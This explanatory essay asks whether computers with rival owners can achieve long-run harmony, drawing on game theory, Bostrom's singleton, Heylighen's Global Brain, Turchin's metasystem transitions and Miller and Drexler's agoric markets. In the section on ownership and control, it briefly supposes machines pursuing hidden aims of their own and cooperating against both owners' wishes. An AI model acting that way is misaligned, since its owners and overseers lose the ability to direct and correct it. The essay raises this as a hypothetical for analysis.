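# Rival Owners of Powerful Computers and the Prospect of Long-Run Technological Harmony

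## What technological harmony would mean when machines have rival owners

Technological harmony is the prospect that computers and other advanced machines will work together instead of against each other as they grow more capable and more closely connected. Writers on the long-run future of technology disagree about how likely it is. Some expect a single cooperative system that spans the planet. Others answer that powerful computers have owners, mostly companies and states, and that these owners compete. An owner here is whoever decides what a computing system does, whether or not they legally own the hardware. The debate draws on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), economics, game theory and international relations.

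To illustrate the two expectations, suppose a new fungus starts to kill wheat in one province. In the cooperative case, field sensors detect the damage, laboratory systems on another continent identify the fungus the same day, and shipping systems send grain towards the places that will run short. Nobody directs the whole response. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen had something like this in mind in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), which forecast that the World Wide Web would turn into a "Global Brain", with an intelligence spread over the whole network.

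If the machines had rival owners, a trading firm's system might spot the fungus first, in satellite images, and the firm could buy up wheat before anybody else knew. A government's system might recommend a ban on exports. A seed company's system might find a resistant strain, which the company would then patent. Every machine would do its job well, and people in the importing countries would still go hungry. The sensors and cables would be the same as before, but they would serve different purposes. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell a network with rival owners from a harmonious one. Heylighen's early examples of distributed intelligence were Wikipedia and Google's search engine, and Google is a company with shareholders and competitors.

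### Three claims that people run together

The argument that powerful machines will never be in harmony because they have different owners depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The division claim is that ownership will stay divided. This forecast about power is wrong if one owner overtakes all the rest, or if the owners merge or submit to a common authority.

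The conflict claim is that divided owners will have conflicting interests. But separate owners sometimes want the same thing, as when two rival banks both want the electricity grid to stay up. Their interests can also partly overlap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, competes with the AI company Anthropic but also owns part of it, so it gains something when Anthropic does well. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* put Alphabet's expected stake after Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing at about 13.7%, and Amazon's at about 14.7%.

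The exclusion claim is that conflicting interests rule out harmony. Someone can accept that ownership is divided and that the owners' interests conflict but still reject this claim, as people do whenever they sign a contract with a competitor. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what "harmony" means.

### Three senses of harmony

In its weakest sense, harmony is compatibility, meaning that machines with different owners can exchange data and services. For example, a customer of one email company can write to a customer of another. Rivalry does limited damage here, because an email service that couldn't reach other companies' customers would be worth little, although an owner who already has most of the customers may gain by shutting the others out. But owners can use the same connection to order spare parts or to break into each other's machines, so compatibility can increase while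 relations between them get worse.

Peaceful coexistence requires more, namely that owners and their machines settle their conflicts without destructive fighting or ruinous races. Two neighbours who dislike each other and disagree about a boundary coexist peacefully if they hire a surveyor instead of pulling down the fence. Coexistence in this sense presupposes rivalry, since without it there would be no conflicts to settle.

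The political scientist Robert Keohane made the same point about states in *After Hegemony* (1984). He reserved the word "harmony" for the case where each actor's policies, pursued with no thought for anybody else, automatically help the others reach their goals. He thought this was rare in world politics. Actors cooperate when they adjust policies that clash, or might clash, to one another. If they don't try, the result is discord. His example was trade between friendly countries, which causes discord even though consumers gain from cheap imports and exporters gain from larger markets. Some industries lose, and governments protect them in ways that push the costs abroad. Governments then negotiate to reduce the discord. On this account, conflicting interests rule out harmony, but cooperation only makes sense where interests conflict or might conflict. Keohane also cited studies of international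 crises in which threats combined with promises brought about more cooperation than persuasion and good example alone.

Common purpose is the strongest sense of harmony. Machines with a common purpose pursue one shared set of aims, like a person's two hands tying a shoelace, where neither hand can gain at the other's expense. Rival ownership rules this out almost by definition, because machines that carry out the aims of owners who want incompatible things do not share one set of aims, even if they deal with each other peacefully. Common purpose would require the owners' aims to converge, one owner's aims to prevail, or the machines to stop serving their owners.

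Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "harmony" to mean either common purpose or coexistence. A person who says that rivalry makes common purpose impossible does not contradict a person who says that rivals can coexist.

### Ownership and control

At the end of 2026 the strongest AI systems belong to a few American companies, chiefly Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Google's models held the top three places in the website Arena's public ranking for 16 to 22 November. Meta was fourth, Anthropic seventh, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd. Arena ranks models by users' blind votes rather than by tests of ability.

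Shareholdings in such a company are a poor guide to who decides what its machines do. In October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's commercial arm and Microsoft held roughly 27%, yet the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The gap between shareholding and control is even wider at Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The seven founders hold it through a separate company. A trust with its own special share elects and removes the majority of the board. The public can therefore buy a large part of Anthropic without controlling either the shareholder vote or the board. If an owner is defined as whoever decides, the founders, the directors and the trust matter more than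 most stockholders.

Even when we know who controls a company, we still have to ask what determines its machine's behavior. In the simplest case, the machine does what its owner wants, so any conflict between owners becomes a conflict between their machines. The conflict claim matters most in that case.

A machine might instead act on aims of its own, which its owner did not choose and may not know about. Knowing who owns it would then be much less useful for predicting its behavior. Machines could fight each other even if their owners were friendly. Machines with rival owners could also cooperate against the wishes of both owners, so harmony among machines is not necessarily good for people.

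Law and markets can also steer a machine without taking it from its owner. A delivery company's driverless van follows the company's route, but it stops at red lights because the law requires it and avoids the toll road because the toll is high. The law and the toll change which actions serve the company's aims without changing the aims themselves. Real systems mix all of these influences, and the proportions can shift over time, so a forecast based on ownership alone assumes that machines will keep obeying their owners.

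### One authority at the top, or several powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, which *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. In such a scenario, several independent actors hold advanced AI and none controls the rest.

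Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. It could be a dictator, a giant computer or a democratic world republic. He also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all come to accept the same basic values, or one in which a moral code has spread everywhere because those who follow it favour others who do. A singleton could contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

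A singleton can therefore exist without a common purpose. A world republic could use courts and police to maintain peaceful coexistence among thousands of competing companies, each with its own machines. A multipolar world might also reach coexistence, through bargains that no higher authority enforces, or it might fail to. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known simple model of such a problem.

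### How two sensible owners can both lose

Suppose companies A and B each run an AI system that searches widely used software for security flaws. Each company can share what its system finds or hide it. A company that hides its discoveries can repair its own computers while its rival stays exposed. The table shows the points each company receives for each result, with A's first. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the usual values for this game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

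| | B shares | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A hides** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 points by sharing and 5 by hiding. If B hides, A gets nothing by sharing and 1 by hiding. Hiding is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hide and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by sharing.

Mutual hiding is a Nash equilibrium because neither company can do better by changing its own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no change could benefit one party without harming another. Mutual hiding fails this standard, since moving from 1 each to 3 each would benefit both companies. Pareto-optimality is a modest standard and doesn't require fairness. The outcome in which A gets 5 and B gets nothing meets it, because any change would leave A with less.

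The same table shows the difference between positive-sum and negative-sum interactions. An interaction is positive-sum when the gains and losses of all parties add up to more than zero, and negative-sum when they add up to less. If both companies are sharing and A switches to hiding, A gains 2 points and B loses 3, a joint loss of 1. If B then hides too, B gains 1 and A loses 4, a joint loss of 3. Each company improved its own position when it switched, but together they lost 4 points. Returning to mutual sharing would be positive-sum, but neither company can do it alone.

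Neither company was malicious or made a mistake, so smarter machines would not solve the problem by themselves. A system that calculated perfectly for A alone would also choose to hide, only faster. Changing the payoffs would help. If a law fined each company 3 points for hiding, hiding would bring 2 points instead of 5 against a company that shares, and minus 2 instead of 1 against a company that hides. Sharing would then be the better choice in both cases. A singleton could impose such a fine on anybody, but independent powers need some other way to change the payoffs.

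### Why it matters that rivals meet again

One such way needs no authority. Suppose the companies play the game every month and remember what the other did. Each shares until the other hides something, and after that hides for good. Let *p* be the chance, after any month, that they will play for another. Game theorists call this chance the "shadow of the future".

If *p* is 0.9, the companies' dealings last ten months on average. A company that always shares gets 3 points a month, for an expected total of 30. A company that hides from the start gets 5 points in the first month and 1 in every later month, for an expected total of 14, so sharing is better. If *p* is only 0.2, the expected totals are 3.75 points for sharing and 5.25 for hiding, so hiding is better again. With these payoffs and this rule, sharing is the better choice when *p* is above 0.5.

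Milder rules can work too. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won a second tournament against 63 entrants who had all seen the results of the first. But in a close replication two decades later, it came fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

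One weakness of tit-for-tat is that it handles mistakes badly. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally hide by accident, each slip sets off a long string of retaliation, and over a long game their average falls from 3 points a round towards 2.25, which is what they would get by tossing coins. Programs that forgive some offences do better when errors are rare, though programs that forgive too much can be exploited. The game with mistakes may be the more realistic version for machines that act on imperfect information about each other.

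Sharing can also break down if both companies know which month is the last. Neither has a reason to share in that month, because there is no later month in which to punish the other for hiding. Since both will hide in the last month whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to share in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. But in long games with a fixed end, people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument depends on more perfect reasoning, and more certainty about the other side's reasoning, than people have. It is not obvious whether machines would resemble people in this respect.

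Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, even when the game has no known ending. Permanent mutual hiding is still an equilibrium, because a company that expects its rival to hide every month does best to hide too. A mathematical result known as the folk theorem shows that if the players care enough about the future, there are equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. The equilibrium two rivals settle into depends on their history and what they expect of each other, as well as on the payoffs.

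All of this also assumes that owners care about their own points. Keohane noted that governments sometimes want high status, which not everybody can have, and may refuse a deal that benefits them because it benefits others more. If A and B care only about their lead over each other, they gain nothing by cooperating, however many rounds they play, because mutual sharing and mutual hiding both give a lead of zero. Future rounds also matter less to an owner who expects to pull so far ahead that its rival can no longer retaliate.

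## Forecasts of a single planetary mind and the objection from competition, 1938–2010

Repeated games can lead two rivals to cooperate while remaining separate. From the 1930s on, several scientists and writers forecast that people and their machines would join into one thinking system spanning the planet, leaving no separate players to compete. They hoped for common purpose, not just peaceful coexistence, but disagreed about what would bring it about. Most said little about who would own the system's parts.

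### What would unite the planet

In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of his lectures and essays, the English novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia, an institution that would stay in touch with every university and research institute and sort, summarise and compare their findings. Libraries and schools everywhere would receive the results in twenty to forty volumes, which the editors would keep revising. Students would read any document they liked at home, on microfilm. The organisation might be a network, centralised mentally but perhaps not physically. Wells also wanted a federal world state with control over aviation, money and natural resources, but he thought people first needed "a unified mind for the job".

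He complained that scattered private owners ran production and trade badly, and that a stubborn newspaper proprietor had more influence on events than all the universities. But he thought knowledge had to come first, because he expected little from taking property from its owners before somebody knew how to manage it better.

The weak step in this plan is the assumption that people who know the same things will want the same things. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players know every payoff and still fail to cooperate. An encyclopaedia could end the conflicts that ignorance causes, but not a conflict between two companies that understand each other perfectly. Wikipedia comes close to Wells's encyclopaedia, but it has not brought the world peace he expected. Its English edition had over 3 million articles by 2010, as Heylighen notes in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history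 of these forecasts.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, expected evolution to unite human minds. He held that consciousness grows with the number of connections between a system's parts. A planet whose people exchange more and more thoughts should therefore become conscious as a whole, inside what he called "a single thinking envelope". The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955.

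Later writers tried to estimate the threshold. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a new level of organisation emerges at about ten billion parts, roughly the number of neurons in a brain, and that the human population was nearly there. Heylighen objected that the brain seems to have 100 billion neurons, which undermines the comparison. The argument would be weak even with the right number, because closely connected parts can still be in conflict, as two armies shelling each other are.

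The American poet Richard Brautigan gave the hope its best-known literary form in 1967 with his poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace." It describes a meadow where computers and animals live in harmony, and where people are free from work and have returned to nature. The machines maintain this harmony by looking after everybody, and the poem doesn't mention anyone who owns them.

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist and dissident who later became an American, was more interested in how such a mind would form. *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977) describes evolution as a series of steps in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. He expected people to take the next step by connecting their nervous systems directly, and wrote in 1981 that this might merge their souls into one. He had lived under totalitarian government and insisted that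 the larger being would depend on its members' freedom and creativity.

In *Metaman* (1993), the biologist Gregory Stock argued that everyday technology was already joining humanity into a single organism. He compared the growth of railway and communication networks with the growth of arteries and nerves in an embryo. The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He argued that the whole interconnected system of technology, which he called the "technium", has long-run tendencies of its own, including one towards greater mutual dependence. If Kelly is right, owners can choose the details of a technology, and perhaps how fast it spreads, but they have much less say over where technology as a whole is going.

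### How a metasystem transition works

Turchin called his step a metasystem transition. It starts with any working system, S. Copies of S appear, possibly with small differences, then join up, and something new begins to control what they do and how many there are. *The Metasystem Transition*, an explanation by Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls the resulting larger system, S′, a metasystem with respect to S.

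The new control can be very crude at first. In the earliest many-celled organisms it only held the cells together. Later the cells specialised and formed tissues and organs, and a nervous system took over much of the control. The controller is often made from the same material as the things it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Integration and differentiation* points out, for example, that nerve cells are modified cells. A government likewise consists of people, who have their own interests.

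Once S′ works, it can serve as the S of another transition. Turchin and Joslyn describe a series of these transitions, in which each level controls the activity of the level below. Control of position is movement, and control of movement is a simple reflex. Several levels higher, control of associations between ideas is human thinking, and control of human thinking is culture.

Turchin and Joslyn find the same pattern in computers. The highest activity of a mechanical calculator is arithmetic. In a computer with a stored program, the program controls the arithmetic. The programming language Fortran added a third level, a translator that turns what the user writes into the program that the machine runs. They add in passing that a human user always sits at the top of this hierarchy and so need not be mentioned, but that user matters more than the other levels to a forecast of harmony between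 machines.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys 500 copies of a warehouse robot, adds a program that directs them, and equips some for the freezers and others for heavy lifting. That is a complete metasystem transition. If a rival chain does the same across town, there are two metasystems, and nothing in the mechanism merges them. The same is true of armies formed from conscripts, Turchin and Joslyn's own example, which states often build because other states have them. A planetary mind would require another transition, with the owners' separate systems as the copies.

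### The objection from competition

The most thorough argument against expecting that last transition came from Turchin's own circle. Francis Heylighen worked with Turchin and Joslyn on the Principia Cybernetica Project, an online effort to develop Turchin's philosophy. He made the argument with Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who had studied hostility between groups. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) accepted that metasystem transitions happen but denied that groups of similar members undergo them easily.

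They begin by arguing that systems of the same kind tend to depend on the same resources, so they get in each other's way. Trees in a forest all need light. If one grows a little taller, it shades its neighbours, and they must grow taller too. The trees end up with long trunks that take a lot of energy to grow and can snap in storms, yet on average they get no more light than before. A tree that stopped at a sensible height would be left in the dark. Soft drink companies compete in a similar way when they sell nearly the same product at nearly the same price and spend more and more on advertising to win each other's customers.

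Harmony is easier between systems that differ from each other. In a lichen, an alga makes organic matter from carbon dioxide, and a fungus turns that matter into other things the alga needs, so an improvement in either one helps both. Differences between competitors might therefore reduce the conflict. But competition discourages competitors from differing, because each has to match what its rivals do, and an established company that tries an unusual recipe will probably lose more customers than it wins.

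Heylighen and Campbell classify these relations by how an improvement in one system affects another. They measure improvement by fitness, which is how likely a system is to survive and multiply. The numbers below illustrate the five cases in their table when system A's fitness rises by 10. The last column shows how far A ends up ahead of the other system if the two started with equal fitness.

| Case | Change for A | Change for B | Sum | A's lead |
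|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-competitive | +10 | −15 | −5 | 25 |
| Competitive | +10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Partially competitive | +10 | −4 | 6 | 14 |
| Independent | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Synergetic | +10 | +3 | 13 | 7 |

The trees belong in the first row and the lichen in the last. Heylighen and Campbell think the partially competitive case may be the most common, because most systems share some resources but not all. In this case the sum is 6 but B is still worse off, so "positive-sum" does not mean harmonious. If A gave B 5 of its 10 points, A would keep 5 and B would be 1 point up, so both would gain. But A has no reason to do this unless somebody can force it to or B can offer something in return.

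In the last column, A's lead grows as the move gets worse for the pair as a whole. An owner who cares only about its lead would choose the move in the first row, which destroys more than it creates, over the one in the last. Large leads also strengthen the pressure to copy whatever is winning. According to Heylighen and Campbell, this speeds up small improvements but makes it less likely that anyone finds a very different and much better arrangement.

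A second difficulty is that selection works faster on parts than on wholes. In a group of ten members who can each behave in three ways, one member can try all its options in three attempts, but the group has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. The best combination for the group may also require several members to change at once. Long before the group finds it, each member will have settled on the behavior that suits it individually.

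This part of the argument is stronger for evolution than for companies and states. Heylighen and Campbell stress that blind variation can't anticipate a later reward, so cooperation that is rewarded only after a long time won't evolve. People in companies and states can foresee the reward and sign a contract. Good foresight shortens the search for ways to cooperate, but it doesn't make the members want the same result.

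Free riders cause trouble even when everybody has found the best arrangement. Suppose ten companies each pay 10 into a fund for repairing software they all use, and each payment produces a benefit worth 20, which all ten share equally. If everybody pays, each company receives 20 and is 10 ahead. If one company stops paying, each company receives 18, which leaves the nine that still pay 8 ahead and the free rider 18 ahead. Any other company can also gain 8 by stopping, but if they all stop, none of them gets any benefit.

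Competition between groups might solve this problem, since groups that pay into a fund do better than groups that don't. Biologists call this group selection. *Human society*, a short text by Heylighen and Campbell on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the usual objection, which is that the selfish members of a generous group share its success without contributing, and so leave more descendants than the generous members. Most evolutionary biologists at the time rejected group selection for this reason. Heylighen and Campbell had become less sure, partly because of work by David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober. They thought both kinds of selection might act on people at once, which would help explain why people are torn between helping their group and helping themselves.

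Even if group selection works, it needs several groups, some of which fail and are replaced by others. Companies, ant nests and nations meet this condition, but the planet does not, because there is only one. Heylighen and Campbell therefore saw no obvious process that would select for unity at world level, and doubted Turchin's prediction that nations would inevitably organise themselves under one government. Their argument removes a reason to expect unity but does not show that it is impossible, since people might still create it by design.

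### How cells and ants solved the problem

Cooperation on a huge scale exists in nature, so something must be able to hold free riders back. Heylighen and Campbell propose that shared control does this. Under shared control, the same instructions govern all the members, who cannot change them separately.

The cells of an animal carry the same genes. A liver cell will never have descendants outside the body, but the egg or sperm cells can pass on the genes it carries. What is good for those genes is therefore mostly good for the whole animal. Cells still compete to divide despite their shared genes, so bodies need chemical signals between neighbouring cells to start and stop division. Cancer can develop when some cells escape these controls.

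Ants and bees have a weaker form of shared control, because workers in the same nest are similar but not identical. Each worker would gain by breeding, but also gains by stopping her sisters from breeding. So the workers spread a chemical from the queen that suppresses fertility, and eat their sisters' eggs. Once only the queen can breed, a worker can pass on her genes only by helping the nest. The rivalry remains, however, and if a bee colony loses its queen, the workers start competing to reproduce.

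The record of evolution suggests that joining cells together is much easier than dividing labour among them. Heylighen and Campbell quote figures from the biologist Leo Buss, who looked at 23 lineages of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. In 17 of them, at least some members had become multicellular. Only 3 of those 17, the plants, the fungi and the animals, had developed differentiated cells in more than a handful of species. Buss's count can't be used to estimate the odds for computers, which have designers, but it shows that connection alone seldom produced anything like a body.

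Machines may fit this biological pattern better than people do. A company can run a million copies of one program and change them all overnight, which gives it tighter control over them than any queen has over her nest. But it has that control only over machines under its own authority. Each owner's machines could therefore become more united without the owners becoming any friendlier, just as ants can cooperate within their nest and still fight another nest over food.

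### Four ways to restrain selfish people

Humans are not clones, and they all keep the ability to reproduce. Heylighen and Campbell think that culture supplies much of the shared control that genes do not. People tend to adopt the majority belief around them, so a small majority for a rule grows into near unanimity, and anyone who breaks it faces pressure from everyone else. Heylighen and Campbell review four kinds of control that societies have used to maintain cooperation.

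The simplest is mutual monitoring. People who live or work together can see who cheats and can punish or shun them. This works well in a village, but badly in a population where most people never meet. It can also protect the wrong group. Factory line workers usually know whose work is sloppy, but often cover for each other against the managers.

Internalised restraint is control by conscience, and it works even when nobody is watching. Heylighen and Campbell suggest that the first large states built it up through religion. Even extravagant royal tombs had a use, in their view, because the waste showed that the rulers themselves believed in an afterlife with rewards and punishments. But beliefs drift apart in a large population, and people then feel bound by different rules.

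Legal control can cover far more people, because specialists such as police and judges enforce written rules. It is not enough on its own, since no country can put a policeman next to every citizen, and clever people find loopholes in any wording. The people at the centre also have unusual opportunities to benefit themselves. In laboratory experiments, groups of five had to assemble the best poker hand from cards held by different members. They did best when one person acted as a hub for all messages, even if that person was the least able of the five. A hub is so useful that a group can still benefit when the person in that position takes a large share of the gain.

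Markets restrain greed through prices. A baker who charges too much loses customers without an official having to step in. Markets adapt quickly, but they are prone to booms and crashes. They also depend on the other controls, because in every sale, including one between computer programs, each side has a chance to take what the other provides without delivering its own part.

The four controls are unevenly available to rival owners of powerful machines. Companies in the same country can sue each other, but there is no world police force to which governments can turn. Mutual monitoring may be more promising than it first appears, because the leading AI developers are few and watch one another closely. But a small group of companies that know each other well could also collude against their customers.

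### Why solidarity needs outsiders

Moving from nations to the world raises a further problem. Conformity makes people within a group more alike and different groups less alike. Groups whose beliefs help them cooperate then tend to grow or win at the expense of others. So the process that teaches people to be loyal to each other takes place in competition with other groups. Heylighen and Campbell call the result "clique selfishness", in which members do what is best for their own group regardless of the effect on others.

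An outside threat strengthens loyalty within a group. In an earlier survey of theories about conflict between groups, Campbell and the anthropologist Robert LeVine found one principle more widely supported than any other: war with outsiders creates peace inside the group. Insecure leaders can exploit this by exaggerating foreign threats. A country's scientists, companies and army may then cooperate better than ever on a powerful computer, making the country look harmonious from the inside while its relations with its neighbours get worse.

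Tribes grew into city-states, and city-states into nations, by uniting against their neighbours. Humanity as a whole has no neighbours, so this method can't unite it, and it makes that union harder to reach by setting groups against each other. A danger such as a pandemic might take the place of an enemy, but it doesn't threaten everybody equally, and some groups may see a chance to gain from it.

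Heylighen and Campbell left open the possibility of world unity. They disagreed with Turchin, who treated society as a kind of organism, and with the psychologist William Powers, who denied any control above the level of individuals. They saw a trend towards greater integration, thought that global computer networks might spread helpful beliefs, and called designing a peaceful world order the highest priority. The only prediction they considered safe was that individual and group selfishness would lead to major conflicts along the way.

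### Heylighen's later answer

Twelve years later, *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) presented a much more hopeful model, although it kept the earlier admission that people are ambivalent about their societies. Heylighen compared humanity with a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also live separately, rather than with an ant nest. He avoided the question of whether society really is an organism, because it was enough for him that treating it as if it were one helped to explain what was going on.

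The main change concerned control. A body seems to need something to steer it, and critics feared that a planetary body would need a dictator. Heylighen replied that the market already keeps supply close to demand without anyone in charge. If copper runs short, its price rises, mining companies produce more to earn more, and the price falls again. A thermostat works on the same principle, but in a market the sensing and the response are spread over millions of buyers and sellers.

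In 2007 Heylighen held that small changes in price produce large enough responses to count as control. This is a stronger claim than he had made with Campbell in 1995, when they wrote that a market differs from a true control system because its corrections are generally smaller than the disturbances that cause them and it has no fixed target. Both works rely on general reasoning and examples, not price measurements, so the later one doesn't really settle the disagreement.

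Heylighen describes the market's goal as the collective desire of all consumers, but prices respond only to the wants of buyers who can pay. A hungry family with no money therefore adds nothing to demand, while a trading firm hoarding grain adds a great deal. The loop can work as Heylighen describes and still serve some people far better than others.

Heylighen expected the superorganism to increase freedom and diversity. He based this on a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are different situations to deal with. No central office can have that many for a whole society, so it does better to set goals and let others decide how to meet them. A hospital, for example, can tell a cleaning firm which rooms must be clean and leave the methods to the firm. The Soviet Union tried to manage such details centrally, and its planners could not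 work out how many shoes people needed. Heylighen did see a role for governments where markets fail, as they do with pollution, partly because voters can replace a bad government but not the global market.

He also thought that mutual dependence would make it harder for any one organisation to dominate the rest. That holds if the dependence is roughly equal. If a small company could not survive a week without a large one, but the large one could replace it in a month, the large company has power over the small one.

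Heylighen later argued that the web removes much of the temptation to free-ride. Knowledge doesn't run out when people share it, and someone who publishes a useful program gains a reputation and suggestions for improving it. Wikipedia and open-source software are good evidence that this can work on a large scale. But some knowledge, such as knowledge of an undisclosed security flaw, is valuable because others lack it. We should therefore expect people to share encyclopaedia articles much more readily than trade secrets or military plans.

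### How the 2007 forecasts have fared

Heylighen made his model testable by venturing that most of the developments he described would happen within 10 to 20 years, by 2027 at the latest, and that the superorganism itself would be obvious to everyone within half a century. He wrote that one failed prediction should make people think harder, and that several would be a good reason to abandon the model.

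His technical forecasts have proved the most accurate. He expected the web to learn from its users, to answer loosely worded questions by association, and to carry out tasks such as finding and ordering a product. Search engines, recommendation systems and AI assistants now do all of this. But he thought the web could gain these abilities without sophisticated AI, as links between pages grew stronger with use and the whole web became one associative memory. Instead, separate companies built competing products, trained largely on text from the shared web, so the functions of a global brain now exist in several versions with different owners. The automated tunnels he expected to carry goods into people's basements remain rare.

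In the article, published in March 2007, he suggested that easier exchange of goods and information might explain the low inflation and surprisingly stable growth of recent years. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s began months later. But he had also warned that easier exchange makes speculation more dangerous and helps infectious diseases spread, and the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic supported these warnings.

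Heylighen thought the world was unlikely to split into rival blocs, for three reasons. Countries that cut themselves off would lose trade and technology and fall behind, as the communist bloc had done in the Cold War. Global communication would push everybody towards the same standards. And people everywhere already shared the same basic values.

Some later events fit this. The euro, which he cited as a case of countries resisting integration, grew from 13 member states in 2007 to 21 in 2026. But Britain left the European Union in 2020, and Russia has put up with years of sanctions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. North Korea, one of his examples of a country that isolation would push towards change, is still a closed dictatorship.

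China is a bigger problem for the argument because it did not fall behind. It grew rich by trading with the rest of the world while keeping one-party rule and blocking many foreign websites, so it got much of the benefit of belonging without accepting other countries' political rules. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. Heylighen's argument is about countries that choose to drop out, and it barely covers a powerful country that limits its rival's access.

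The forecast of a global consensus on values has the weakest support. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested the general idea in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had diverged, most of all on tolerance and self-expression and between rich Western countries and the rest, although neighbouring countries had become more alike. These findings are closer to the pattern Heylighen and Campbell described in 1995, with agreement inside groups and growing differences between them, than to Heylighen's 2007 forecast.

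Heylighen could reply that such surveys measure the details, and that people in every culture still value health, honesty, safety and freedom and condemn murder and theft. The members of the United Nations unanimously adopted a common list of development goals in 2015. But people already agreed on these basic values when Heylighen wrote, as he said himself, so their agreement today can't show that a consensus has emerged since. He also forecast that societies would bring their standards and rules into line, and there the record is mixed at best. More countries have abolished capital punishment, his own example of a disagreement, since 2007, but China, Iran and the United States still carry out executions.

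Rules of this kind matter more for machines than general values do. Two governments can both say they value safety and honesty, yet give their news-filtering software opposite lists of what to delete.

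## Computers as traders and the power of those who own them, from 1988

Two computers can trade even when their owners disagree about what to delete. One may have spare storage that the other needs for a job. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running whole networks of computers on such trades. Mark Miller worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They called their design "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace, and meant it for networks whose programs serve different owners with different goals. The idea of selling computer time to the highest bidder was older. CommerceNet, a group that promoted electronic commerce, repeats a claim that the idea began with the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned time on a shared machine in 1968.

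### Property rights for programs

Programs need property before they can trade. By the 1980s programmers had started to give each part of a large program its own protected data, because parts kept changing data that others relied on. Miller and Drexler thought computer science had thus reinvented property rights, and they wanted to extend the protection to processing time and storage. Each program would have a budget, pay for what it used and sell what it could spare. It could contact another program only if it had created that program, received the contact from its own creator, or received it from a program that already had it.

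Prices would then coordinate the programs. Suppose a translation program pays 3 for processor time, 1 for storage and 2 to a dictionary service, and charges its customers 7. The remaining 1 goes to its author as a royalty. If a hospital nearby suddenly needs a lot of computing, the price of processor time might rise to 5. The translation program now loses money at its old price, so it charges more, waits until night or switches to a method that uses more storage and less processor time. Each of these responses frees processor time for the hospital, even though the translation program has no information about the hospital.

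Heylighen and Campbell warned that a market depends on other controls, because each side of a sale might take the goods without paying. Miller and Drexler had a partial answer. Human law mostly punishes theft after it happens, but the designers of a computer system can make some kinds of theft impossible, such as reading another program's memory. They can't guarantee that a translation will be accurate, so Miller and Drexler relied on reputation for that, and on deposits that a new seller would forfeit for bad work. Both sides would have to trust a third party to hold the deposit and judge the work.

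A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* by Drexler and Miller (1988), shows how trade can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose three companies each store a file on their own machine. The first file refers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so each looks necessary even though nobody uses any of them. Moving all three files to one machine could reveal the waste, but that means handing data to a competitor. Drexler and Miller's solution is to charge each file rent. A useful file can cover its rent with what its users pay for it. The three useless files together have no income, so they run out of money and the machines delete them.

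They did not expect everything to be for sale. Bargaining and bookkeeping have costs, which for a very small task exceed any benefit. Programs would therefore group into something like firms, which would coordinate their own programs by orders and trade with outsiders.

### A small auction

Drexler and Miller proposed auctioning processor time in short slices. The highest bidder gets the slice but pays only the second-highest bid. A program can't do anything, including raise its bid, until it gets some processor time, so they compared an auction with fixed bids to selling wake-up pills to a sleeping crowd. Their design therefore allows a program's bid to rise automatically while it waits.

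Suppose a hospital has one urgent scan to analyse and bids 9 for a single slice of processor time. A bank wants as many slices as it can get for checking payments, and bids 5 every time because each slice is worth 5 to it. A student's weather model can wait, so its bid starts at 0 and rises by 2 per slice.

| Slice | Hospital | Bank | Student | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | Hospital | 5 |
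| 2 | – | 5 | 2 | Bank | 2 |
| 3 | – | 5 | 4 | Bank | 4 |
| 4 | – | 5 | 6 | Student | 5 |

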